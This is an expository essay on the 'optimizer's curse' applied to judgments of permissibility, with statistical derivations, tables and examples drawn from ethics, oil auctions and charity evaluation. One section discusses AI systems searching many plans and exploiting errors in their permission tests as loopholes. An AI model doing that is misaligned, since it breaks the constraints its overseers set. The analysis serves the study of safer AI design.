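# The optimizer's curse in judgments of what is permitted

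## Choosing the best action among those that look permitted

In many decisions, an agent first rules out the actions it judges forbidden and then takes the most valuable of the rest. An agent that decides this way tends to pick actions whose permissibility it has overestimated, even if its individual judgments are right on average. This effect is related to the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than estimated. Here the agent overestimates how safely the action lies within a moral or legal limit, rather than how much good it will do.

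Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes a man named Gary who is late for work and has an absolute duty not to kill. Gary can stay at home, drive a well-maintained car or drive a very unsafe one. Barrington sets the disvalue of killing one person at 10 million units and excludes any action whose expected disvalue from broken duties exceeds 1,000, which means any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. This excludes the unsafe car. The well-maintained car has a 1 in a million chance of killing someone, so its expected disvalue is 10 and it passes, as does staying at home. Gary then compares these two options by overall value and drives the well-maintained car if getting to work is worth more than 10 units.

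Barrington calls this rule Filtered Maximization. Because the filter works on expected disvalue, severity counts as well as probability. On the same figures, an action that would kill two people passes the filter only if its risk is at most 1 in 20,000. The good an action would do has no bearing on this first step. The unsafe car would still be filtered out even if it could take Gary to a meeting that would make millions of people happier.

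In this story Gary knows his probabilities. Suppose instead that he has twenty cars, some much faster than others, and relies on a mechanic who mistakenly fails some safe cars and clears a few dangerous ones. Gary then takes the cleared car he likes best. If the fast cars also tend to be the dangerous ones, he is quite likely to choose one that the mechanic cleared by mistake.

### Constraints, facts and evidence

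Gary's duty is a side constraint, the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a limit on what an agent may do in pursuit of its goals. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* gives the example of a sheriff who can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people. If his goal were simply to save as many innocent lives as possible, he would have a strong reason to do it, but a side constraint forbids the execution anyway. Tarsney similarly says in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that a theory contains a constraint against lying if it forbids a lie even when that lie would prevent several other lies. A theory is deontological if it contains constraints, and absolutist if it holds that some constraints bind whatever the consequences.

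Whether an action is permitted may depend on the facts or on what the agent has reason to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the difference with Frank Jackson's case of Jill, a physician choosing among three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve the complaint. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, and she cannot tell which is which. Objectively, she ought to prescribe the cure, but given her evidence she ought to prescribe A, although she knows that it is not the best drug.

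Similarly, an action is objectively permitted if it breaks no constraint, and permitted given the evidence if the evidence makes a violation improbable enough. The encyclopedia also distinguishes an agent's evidence from its beliefs, which may not match it. This matters for Gary because, if he takes each inspection report at face value and forgets that he went looking for a fast car among twenty, he may believe something that his evidence as a whole does not support.

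### Margins, estimates and errors

Some notation makes the problem exact. The agent has $n$ options. Option $i$ has a value $v_i$ and a true margin $m_i$, which is how far the option really lies on the permitted side of the line: positive if it is permitted, negative if it is prohibited. The agent cannot observe $m_i$. It has an estimated margin

$$\hat m_i = m_i + e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the error. A positive $e_i$ means that the agent has overestimated the margin by that amount.

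Take the line to be a limit of 10 fatal accidents per 100,000 trips. A car that really causes 12 has a true margin of −2. If the mechanic puts its rate at 7, the estimated margin is +3, an overestimate of 5. (Accident rates come in degrees. Some wrongs, such as breaking a promise, may not, and errors about them can behave differently.)

A permission test is the rule that lets an action through, for instance "estimated margin at least zero", and a passing action is any action that it lets through, rightly or wrongly. The decision rule under study is then

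$$\text{choose the } i \text{ with the largest } v_i \text{ among those with } \hat m_i \ge 0.$$

The violation rate is the share of actions chosen in this way that are truly prohibited.

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out to zero. If the mechanic inspected the 12-accident car many times, his unbiased readings would average 12. Noise is the random variation between readings, and the standard deviation measures its typical size. When errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them are smaller than one standard deviation. Suppose the mechanic's standard deviation is 4. The car passes whenever he overestimates its margin by 2 or more, which will happen in about 31 of 100 inspections. His readings are unbiased across all 100 inspections, but he has overestimated the margin in every inspection the car passes.

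A prior is the probability distribution an agent assigns to a quantity before it sees the evidence, such as what Gary knows about the accident rates of cars in general. A posterior is the distribution after the agent combines the prior with that evidence. Permission tests can also use posteriors, for example by allowing an action only if the posterior probability that $m_i$ is negative is at most 5%. For a bell-shaped posterior, the average margin must then be at least 1.64 posterior standard deviations above zero, so the less the agent knows, the larger the average margin must be.

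Both kinds of test have counterparts outside ethics. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) compares rules for choosing a strategy within a budget. One rule accepts any strategy whose estimated average cost is within the budget, and the paper describes its weakness as an instance of the optimizer's curse. Another sets aside part of the budget in proportion to the uncertainty of the estimate.

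This can happen even when the agent doesn't want a dangerous car to be safe. Van den Steen (2004) made a similar argument about success in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*. People who try to choose the action most likely to succeed are more likely to choose one whose chances they overestimated than one whose chances they underestimated, so rational people who start from different priors will tend to look overoptimistic. An observer who sees someone repeatedly judge their own most profitable plans to be permitted may suspect self-deception, and may be right, but honest errors combined with a preference for profit could produce the same record.

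The errors can be about morality as well as facts. Tarsney imagines having tickets to a big game on an afternoon when he may have promised to help a friend paint her house. In one version, he cannot remember whether he promised. In another, he knows he agreed, but he was on a strong painkiller at the time and is unsure whether such a promise binds. Tarsney treats the two alike, and Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, argues that the apparent differences between factual and moral uncertainty can be explained away. Others, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that an agent's moral beliefs affect what it ought to do. The statistical effect does not depend on who is right, because an agent that acts on its moral judgments will also act on the mistaken ones.

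### How much risk of a violation is too much

A constraint against killing does not settle how large a risk of killing one may take. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out the absolutist's options. If any risk of violating a constraint makes an action wrong, then practically every action is wrong, since almost anything might break some forgotten promise. If an action is wrong only when it is certain to violate a constraint, constraints almost never apply. The remaining option is the threshold principle, which permits an action only if the agent's credence (degree of belief) that it violates a constraint is below some level $t$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 0.1% as a possible level for killing an innocent person, and allows that the level might vary between constraints.

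One complaint is that any such threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney asks why going to the game should be strictly forbidden at a credence of .28 that it would break a promise, yet not at all wrong at .27.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises a harder objection. Two skiers are heading down a mountain, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless the agent shoots him. The agent's moral theory requires it to kill deliberate attackers in defense of others and absolutely forbids it to kill people who pose a threat innocently. The agent gives each skier, independently, a probability $p$ of being innocent. Suppose the threshold $t$ is 5% and $p$ is 4%. Considered separately, the agent may shoot each skier. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is $2p - p^2$, or 7.84%, so it may not shoot both.

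Jackson and Smith object to judging each shot separately. They suppose that a single bullet could kill both skiers, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed applying the threshold to each potential victim instead of to the total risk. Huemer objects that an agent could then expose a great many people to risks just under $t$, with someone almost certain to suffer, rather than expose one person to a risk just over it. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the difficulty arises for any theory that judges an action by its own risks alone, permits some risks, forbids others and treats morally equivalent actions alike. He argues that other absolutist theories avoid it.

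Tarsney's own defense of thresholds begins from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness (the overall strength of the reasons for choosing it) and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you may have promised to paint this afternoon, but you could go to a game instead. Keeping a promise outranks any enjoyment, breaking one is worse than any boredom, and without a promise the game beats painting. Painting is then at least as good as going to the game without having made a promise only if you did make one, which has probability $p$. Going to the game is that good only if you made no promise, which has probability $1 - p$. So painting dominates exactly when $p$ is at least .5, a threshold that follows from the ranking of outcomes and doesn't have to be chosen separately.

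That threshold is very lax for grave wrongs, since it would let a judge sentence a defendant whom she thought 49% likely to be innocent. Tarsney concedes this and offers .5 as a minimum that other principles may make stricter. In the skiers case, he holds that the agent faces two choices and should assess each separately, even if one bullet carries out both. He admits that, awkwardly, the same shot would become impermissible if the agent could only shoot both skiers or neither.

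Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects multiplying values by probabilities, which most of these proposals rely on. In his view, constraints govern intentional acts, and risk changes which act a person is performing. But he accepts that likelihood can matter. A driver taking food to a famine-stricken town may have to cross farmland in harvest season, when a strictly enforced rule keeps children away, but is not permitted to cross it in July, when they play there. The driver still has to judge how likely children are to be in the field, and can misjudge it.

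Selection is a different problem from the objection from combined acts, which arises even for an agent whose probabilities are all exactly right. An agent that performs only one of its $n$ options does not add risks together, but it has $n$ opportunities to misjudge an action, and it then performs the action it values most among those that pass. Defending a particular value of $t$ does not address this problem, because the agent compares $t$ with a credence that may be wrong.

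### Why constraints appeal to writers on AI safety

The problem matters in practice because some philosophers hope that constraints could make advanced AI systems safer. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, lists reasons to find deontology attractive for this purpose. It is popular with ethicists and the public, logicians have developed formal systems for it, language models have shown promise at sorting acts into its categories, and many versions put avoiding harm first. But D'Alessandro is doubtful. A theory that weighs harms far more heavily than benefits can count against creating new people at all, and a powerful system that took this seriously might threaten human survival. Adding absolute prohibitions to such a theory brings back the question of risk, and a bare threshold gives a system no guidance when every option fails it, even if one would cause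 a thousand deaths and another human extinction.

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, is more hopeful, partly because a system's goals can be evidence about whether it is aligned. Suppose a system's goals favor killing millions of people. Either its makers would want this too, or the system is misaligned, meaning that it does not behave as they want. The first was far less probable from the start, so the goal is strong evidence of misalignment, and a prohibition should improve the system's behavior. Similar reasoning applies to the system's judgments about what the prohibition covers. If it searches through thousands of plans and chooses one that would be very valuable but only just passes the permission test, the choice may be evidence that it has misjudged the plan. Barrington warns that such systems will have a motive to look for loopholes in their duties. An error in the permission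 test can also serve as a loophole, and a system that takes the most valuable action that passes can exploit the error without looking for it.

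## Why the option with the highest estimate disappoints

Gary's choice has two steps, a permission test and then a ranking by value. The optimizer's curse arises in a simpler choice with only the second step, where an agent estimates how good each option is and takes the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named the effect and proved that the agent should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. They wrote for decision analysts, who advise organizations on matters such as how to develop an oil field, and suggested that the curse may be one reason executives distrust such advice.

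### The theorem and its proof

Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ the agent's estimate of it. "True value" here means the expected value the agent would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The true value of a lottery ticket, for example, is its expected payout, regardless of what the ticket goes on to win. A $50,000 consulting study may produce $\hat v_i$, while working out $v_i$ might cost millions.

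The outcome the agent sees after choosing, minus its estimate, is the postdecision surprise, a term that Smith and Winkler took from Harrison and March. A negative surprise is a disappointment. Any single surprise mixes luck with estimation error, but over many decisions the luck averages out, leaving the average of $v_i - \hat v_i$ for the options chosen.

If the estimates are unbiased, an agent that picked options blindly would have an average surprise of zero. Now let $c$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

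$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b .$$

The first inequality holds because $c$ has the highest estimate, and the second because $b$ has the highest true value. The last step is to average over the errors. The true values alone determine which option is $b$, so noise has no say in it, and the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side must therefore average at least zero:

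$$E[\hat v_c - v_c] \ge 0 .$$

Ben-Haim (2019) gives this form of the proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the average disappointment is zero only if the agent is certain to pick the best option. If estimation errors could lead it to pick a worse one, it should expect to be disappointed.

The proof requires only that the estimate of the best option be unbiased, so the result holds even for an agent that underestimates all the others. The errors need not follow a bell curve, be independent or be equally large.

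The disappointment arises because the agent uses the same estimate to choose an option and to predict its value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also shows that a second, independent estimate is right on average if the agent uses it only for the prediction. If Gary chose a car based on one mechanic's report and then had another unbiased mechanic inspect it, the second report would not tend to overrate the car as the first would.

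### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's first example has three options, all truly worth zero. The estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. All three fall below zero only one time in eight, so seven times in eight the winner looks better than it is. The highest of the three estimates averages

$$\frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.85 ,$$

and since the winner is worth nothing, that is also the expected disappointment. It scales with the noise. If the errors have a standard deviation of $1 million, the agent should expect to fall short of its estimate by about $850,000.

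The disappointment grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, about 2 for thirty and about 3.2 for a thousand. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook on the case of thirty options.

The theorem also applies to permissibility margins if the agent chooses the option with the largest estimated margin. Suppose Gary's twenty cars are all equally dangerous and he asks for the one with the largest estimated margin. The highest of twenty errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the mechanic's errors is 4, so the mechanic will overestimate that car's margin by an average of about 7.5 accidents per 100,000 trips, when the legal limit in the example is only 10.

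Options of equal value are the worst case, because the estimates have no real differences to detect. Smith and Winkler also considered three options worth $-\Delta$, $0$ and $\Delta$. The figures they first printed for this case came from a faulty simulation and made the disappointment look much too small. They can still mislead, since Ben-Haim's notes reproduce them. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* their paper, supplied the right ones, which include these:

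| Gap $\Delta$ between neighboring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

Gaps and disappointments are measured in standard deviations of the errors. At a gap of 1.0, the agent picks the best option nearly three times in four, but its choice still falls short of the estimate by more than half a standard deviation on average. Wrong choices account for some of this shortfall, but right choices also disappoint on average, because the agent tends to pass over the best option when its estimate is too low, and those are the cases in which it would have turned out better than estimated.

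In practice, true values vary in less tidy ways. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated an evaluator ranking thirty charities. Their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the evaluator's errors had one of 50. The estimate for the top charity was typically about 50 lives too high, or roughly a quarter of what the charity really achieved. A formula in Arbuzov (2026), *Decision System Engineering*, gives nearly the same answer. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors, $m_n$ the average highest value of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, and $\lambda$ the share of the variance in the estimates that reflects real differences, the expected overestimate is

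$$\sigma \sqrt{1-\lambda}\; m_n .$$

Here $\lambda$ is 0.8, and the formula gives an overestimate of 46 lives. If all thirty charities had been equally good, $\lambda$ would have been zero and the overestimate would have been 102 lives.

### Errors that the options share

So far the errors have been independent, but often they aren't, because the estimates share assumptions. Smith and Winkler mention competing strategies for a research project, which may all depend on one guess about whether the technology will work.

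In a simple example, two options are equally good, each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by $d$, and the agent picks the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent picks an option overestimated by $d$. Both estimates are too low the other 25% of the time, so the average overestimate is $0.75d - 0.25d = 0.5d$. If the errors are always in the same direction, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, and the average overestimate is zero. If the errors are always in opposite directions, one option is always overestimated, the agent always picks it, and the overestimate is $d$.

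Positive correlation between errors weakens the curse because an error that raises every estimate equally cannot change which one is highest. If the options are equally good and their errors are bell-shaped with correlation $\rho$ between each pair, the average disappointment is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times as large as with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

An error shared by all the options' estimates remains whichever option is chosen. An oil company that has overestimated the oil in a field will be disappointed however it develops the field. But choosing the option with the highest estimate doesn't make that error any worse, and if the estimate of the oil is unbiased, such errors will average out over many fields.

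### When the highest estimate is still the best pick

The statistician Andrew Gelman stressed in a July 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, that a disappointing choice need not be a bad one. In his account, a naive estimate of what an optimizer's decisions will achieve is too high, even though the decisions themselves are not bad.

If all the estimates are equally noisy and the agent had the same prior for every option, a higher estimate is evidence of a higher value. The agent should trust none of the estimates completely, but it has no reason to change their ranking. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which combines each estimate with a prior, leaves the ranking unchanged in this case. In titotal's simulation, the charity with the highest estimate was the best in a narrow majority of runs and was usually among the top three in the rest. The evaluator should still fund that charity. The exaggeration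 does harm when the evaluator relies on the number itself, for instance to set a budget or to check whether the charity meets a fixed standard.

Noise is more dangerous when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a company has ten possible projects. Five are sound, each truly worth $10 million, and the company's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $1 million. The other five are truly worth nothing, but they are so speculative that the standard deviation is $10 million. All ten estimates are unbiased. On average, the highest estimate will be about $11.2 million among the sound projects and about $11.6 million among the speculative ones. If the company picks the project with the highest estimate, it will choose a worthless one about 51% of the time, roughly as often as if it had picked at random.

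The problem gets worse as the company considers more projects. With twenty of each kind, it would choose a worthless one about 92% of the time, because each additional speculative project is another chance of a very large overestimate, while the sound projects can hardly look better than they are. Similarly, if Gary ranked cars by estimated margin, models the mechanic had seldom seen would be at the top of the list too often.

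This happens even when the noisy options are as good on average as the others. In another of titotal's simulations, fifteen charities had errors with a standard deviation of 50 lives and fifteen had errors four times as large, while the true effects of both groups came from the same distribution. A charity from the noisier group had the highest estimate 93% of the time. An evaluator that ignored that group and funded the charity with the highest estimate among the other fifteen saved nearly twice as many lives as one that chose from all thirty, because the smaller errors made it easier to identify the good charities.

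Removing a systematic bias from the estimates first doesn't help either. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) describes ten options with fairly precise estimates that all run about 2 units too high, and ten with very noisy estimates that are almost unbiased. The first ten differ more in true value, so the best option is probably one of them. But a noisy option already tends to have the highest estimate, and correcting the bias makes this happen even more often because it lowers the estimates of the first ten.

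How much an agent can do about this depends on what it knows. In *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations*, Mahdian, Mao and Wang (2022) study an agent that knows how noisy each estimate is but has no prior for the true values. They judge a rule by its regret, which is how far the chosen option falls short of the best one on average, under the true values least favorable to the rule. Even with two options and unbiased errors, choosing the option with the highest estimate can produce arbitrarily many times the regret of the best possible rule. They propose subtracting from each estimate an amount that depends only on the distribution of its own error.

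If the errors are symmetric, however, that amount can be zero, and taking the highest estimate stays within a constant factor of the best rule. This guarantee is weak, since the proven constant is 57,000. It is also consistent with the case of the ten projects. Without a prior, the company could not rule out that the speculative projects were as valuable as they looked, and if they were, a rule that always avoided them would do terribly.

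### From oil leases to decision analysis

Oil companies faced a version of the optimizer's curse decades before it was named. In 1971 three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described what economists now call the winner's curse. Several companies bid for drilling rights on a tract worth the same to all of them, each relying on its own experts' estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, the company with the highest one will tend to bid the most and win, and it will often have overestimated the oil.

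Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguishes two forms of the curse. In the harsher form, the winner pays more than the tract is worth. In the milder form, the tract is worth less than the winner's experts estimated, so the company may still profit, but less than it expected. The milder form is the optimizer's curse, except that many bidders each estimate one object instead of one optimizer estimating many options. Correcting for either curse starts with asking what the object or option is worth given that its estimate was the highest. A bidder should become more cautious as the number of rivals grows, and Capen and his colleagues suggested that a company that had outbid fifty others should be worried about having won.

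The lease records fit this account but don't quite prove it. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 leases sold in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau made different assumptions about prices and interest rates and concluded that the companies made money overall. But they also calculated that 12 of 18 large bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

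A classroom experiment gives cleaner evidence, because the true value is known. Bazerman and Samuelson ran 48 auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students underestimated this value on average, guessing $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, which was $2.01 more than a jar was worth.

Researchers had also extended the idea from rival bidders to a single chooser before 2006. Smith and Winkler cite a 1974 note in which K. C. Brown argued that a company's revenue forecasts for capital investments can look biased simply because the company goes ahead with the projects that have high forecasts. Harrison and March (1984) treated postdecision surprise as a general feature of organizations that choose by estimates.

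Gelman recalls that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu were working on the problem independently at about the same time as Smith and Winkler. *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, which the three published in 2007, deals with a long series of choices between two options, whereas Smith and Winkler's paper deals with one choice among many. Adding up the estimates of the preferred options makes the whole series look more valuable than it is.

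Vilkkumaa and Liesiö later estimated how much of a real shortfall comes from selection, using data on 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure projects between 2000 and 2014, with a combined cost overrun of $2.77 billion. They attribute only about 24% of the overrun to biased forecasts and the rest to selection. The split depends on their statistical model, because nobody learned what the rejected alternatives would have cost. They also show with simulated data that comparing forecasts with results for only the selected projects, as analysts often do, tends to exaggerate the bias in the forecasts.

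## What changes when an estimate decides which actions are allowed

If an agent takes the most valuable action that passes the permission test, it selects twice, first by estimated margin and then by value. Smith and Winkler's theorem concerns the ranking by value. The overestimate of the margin arises at the permission test, and would arise even if the agent had only one option. Ranking by value can then leave this error unchanged, reduce it or make it far worse, depending on how an action's value is related to its true margin.

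### Why a threshold is enough

To satisfice is to accept an option because it is good enough, without looking for the best one. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) uses the title phrase to name the systematic overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. He calls it more general than the winner's curse, which requires rival bidders, and the optimizer's curse, which requires several options to compare. The satisficer's curse requires only an estimate and a threshold.

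An action with true margin $m$ passes if its error is at least $-m$. Only the higher errors meet this condition, so their average is above zero, the average of all the errors. This is a case of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the random error in it. The simplest budget rule in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* is biased for the same reason.

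Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, proved a general version of the optimizer's curse for public investments. A planner has an unbiased forecast of each project's payoff and tends to approve projects whose forecasts exceed a cutoff, although other considerations, such as politics, may also matter. If the cutoff affects which projects the planner approves, the payoffs of the approved projects are overestimated on average. The proof doesn't require bell-shaped errors or competition between projects.

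Eliasson and Fosgerau were replying to Bent Flyvbjerg, who had found that transport projects cost more and attract fewer users than forecast. Flyvbjerg argued that honest mistakes would be spread more evenly around zero, so the forecasters must be misrepresenting their projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 projects proposed for Sweden's transport plan, treated the official figures as true, added random errors to the costs and benefits, and approved the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the approved projects' costs and benefits were both about 15% worse than forecast. When it was 50%, they were about 30% worse. Average cost overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection alone could account for overruns of that size. Eliasson and Fosgerau acknowledge that this refutes Flyvbjerg's argument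 but not his conclusion, since some forecasters may have been lying as well.

### How far a passing action is overestimated

If the errors follow a bell curve, the size of the overestimate has an exact formula. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the errors, $\phi$ the standard normal density (the height of the bell curve) and $\Phi$ its distribution function (the area under the curve to the left of a point). An action with true margin $m$ passes with probability $\Phi(m/s)$. To find the average error of such an action when it passes, one averages over the errors from $-m$ upward and divides by that probability:

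$$E[e \mid e \ge -m] \;=\; \frac{1}{\Phi(m/s)}\int_{-m}^{\infty} \frac{e}{s}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{e}{s}\right)de \;=\; s\,\frac{\phi(m/s)}{\Phi(m/s)} .$$

The integral is easy because the slope of $\phi(x)$ is $-x\,\phi(x)$. The formula gives these values, with every margin measured in standard deviations of the error:

| True margin | Chance of passing | Average overestimate if it passes | Average estimated margin if it passes |
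|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 2.37 | 0.37 |
| −1 | 16% | 1.53 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.06 | 2.06 |

A clearly permitted action would pass with almost any error in its estimate, so its passing is little evidence of what the error was. A prohibited action can pass only if the agent overestimates its margin by at least the amount by which it exceeds the limit. The overestimates therefore fall mainly on the actions that should not have passed.

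Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, show that the ratio $\phi(z)/\Phi(z)$ always falls as $z$ rises, but by less than $z$ rises. So the worse an action truly is, the more the agent overestimates its margin when it passes, but its estimated margin is still slightly lower on average than that of a better action that passes. A badly prohibited action that passes usually does so only narrowly, as the last column of the table shows. Statisticians see a similar pattern in published research, where a result often gets attention only if it is statistically significant. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that significant results exaggerate an effect more, relative to its true size, when the study had less chance of detecting it. Geneticists use a two-sided version of the formula, given in *Statistical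 correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability*, to correct the estimated effects of gene variants that passed a significance filter.

Gary's mechanic, whose errors have a standard deviation of 4, passes the 12-accident car 31% of the time. When he does, he overestimates its margin by 4.6 on average, so he reports about 7.4 accidents, well within the limit of 10. A better mechanic, with a standard deviation of 1, would pass the car only 2% of the time and would overestimate its margin by an average of 2.4 when he did. Noisier estimates make a prohibited action more likely to pass and make it appear further within the limit when it does.

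### How many passing actions are prohibited

The formula describes one action whose true margin is known. How many passing actions are prohibited also depends on how the true margins are distributed across the options. In a simple model, the true margins and the errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of all options are then prohibited, and an option passes if its estimated margin is at least zero.

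If we plot each option as a point, with its true margin $m$ on the horizontal axis and its error $e$ on the vertical axis, the points are equally dense in every direction from the center. The share of options in any wedge from the center therefore depends only on the wedge's angle. Passing options lie above the diagonal line $m + e = 0$, in a half-plane of 180 degrees. Those that are prohibited also lie to the left of the vertical axis, in a wedge of 45 degrees, so they make up a quarter of the passing options and an eighth of all options.

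More generally, if the true margins have a standard deviation of $\tau$ around a mean of zero, the share of passing actions that are prohibited is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{s}{\tau}\right).$$

The share is about 15% when errors are half as large as the real differences between options, and about 35% when they are twice as large. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) finds the same tendency when an evaluator selects a top fraction of candidates. In its base case, about half of those selected do not belong in that fraction, compared with a third when the candidates' true values have five times the variance.

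In the model with equal noise and spread, the estimate overstates the margin of prohibited actions that pass by an average of 1.13, exactly three times the average for permitted actions that pass. Prohibited actions make up a quarter of the actions that pass, so they account for half of the total overestimate.

The average overestimate is a poor guide to the number of violations, however. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that a higher cutoff increases the average overestimate among approved projects, and the same holds for permission tests. If the agent in the model demands an estimated margin of at least 1 instead of 0, the average overestimate among passing actions rises from 0.56 to 0.92, but the share that are prohibited falls from 25% to 12%. The stricter test mostly passes actions that are less safe than estimated but still permitted, and overestimating their safety does no harm if all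 that matters is staying on the permitted side.

The average true margin of the passing actions can also mislead, by making a noisier test look safer. Lu and Smits show that at a fixed threshold, more noise can raise the average true value of the selected cases if enough cases would pass without noise. With independent bell-shaped errors, that share must be above about 80%. Suppose 85% of an agent's options are permitted, and the true margins have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect test would pass exactly the permitted options, and their average margin would be 1.31. If the test's errors have a standard deviation of 0.72, the average true margin of the passing actions rises slightly, to 1.32, but about 5% of those actions are prohibited. The average rises because the noise excludes many barely permitted actions, which outweighs the effect of the few prohibited ones it lets in.

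If every error grows by the same factor, the share of passing actions that are prohibited cannot fall. Every prohibited action that already passed will still pass, and others may join them, while some permitted actions will stop passing and no new permitted actions will pass.

### Ranking the passing actions by value

Now the agent has $n$ options and takes the most valuable one that passes. Assume for the moment that it knows each option's value exactly, so only its margin estimates contain errors.

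If value is unrelated to the true margin and to the error, the most valuable passing action is as likely to be a violation as a passing action picked at random. The violation rate therefore stays at 25% however many options the agent considers. Searching through a thousand options can lead to a much more valuable action without increasing the risk of a violation.

The other extreme is a world in which value is exactly the negative of the true margin, so that the worst violation is also the most attractive action. The agent will then choose the passing action with the lowest true margin. If even one prohibited action passes, the agent will choose a prohibited action. Each option has a one in eight chance of being prohibited and passing, so the probability that at least one of them does is

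$$1 - 0.875^{\,n}.$$

This is about 74% for ten options and 98% for thirty. The permission test still wrongly passes only a quarter of the prohibited actions, but the agent examines all of those and picks the one it likes best.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. The table below gives the violation rate for four relationships between value and true margin, leaving out the searches in which nothing passes. (With ten options, that happens about once in a thousand searches. With one option it happens half the time, which is why the last column starts at 25% and not 12.5%.)

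| Number of options | Value equals the true margin | Value unrelated to the margin | Correlation of −0.5 | Value is the negative of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 25% | 42% | 74% |
| 30 | under 0.001% | 25% | 52% | 98% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 25% | 74% | practically 100% |

With a correlation of −0.5, differences in the true margin account for only a quarter of the variation in value, yet the agent breaks the rule more than half the time once it has thirty options. In this model, any negative correlation will eventually push the violation rate toward 100% as options are added, though a weak correlation may require an enormous number of them. Searching more options therefore makes the agent more likely to do something prohibited whenever value and wrongness go together, even though it judges each action as accurately as before.

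*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a calculation of the same form to AI agents that propose changes to themselves and adopt each change whose benchmark result clears a threshold. If none of $N$ proposed changes is a real improvement, and each has a probability $q$ of clearing the threshold by luck, the chance that the agent adopts none of them is at most $(1-q)^N$. With a fixed threshold and enough proposals, the agent will almost certainly adopt a worthless change. The paper proves that, to prevent this, the threshold must grow at least roughly as fast as the logarithm of $N$.

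Search also makes the violations more serious. Errors near a threshold are usually small, and *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) notes that under its model of ratings, most wrong decisions concern candidates close to the threshold. In the model here, only 10% of the prohibited actions that pass are over the threshold by more than one standard deviation. If the agent picked among the passing actions at random, it would commit a violation that large only 2.5% of the time. But if value is the negative of the margin, the agent looks for those actions, and it commits a violation of that size 12% of the time with ten options, 32% with thirty and 72% with a hundred. An evaluation of the permission test that used a random sample of passing actions would find mostly minor mistakes and give little warning of how often the agent would commit serious ones.

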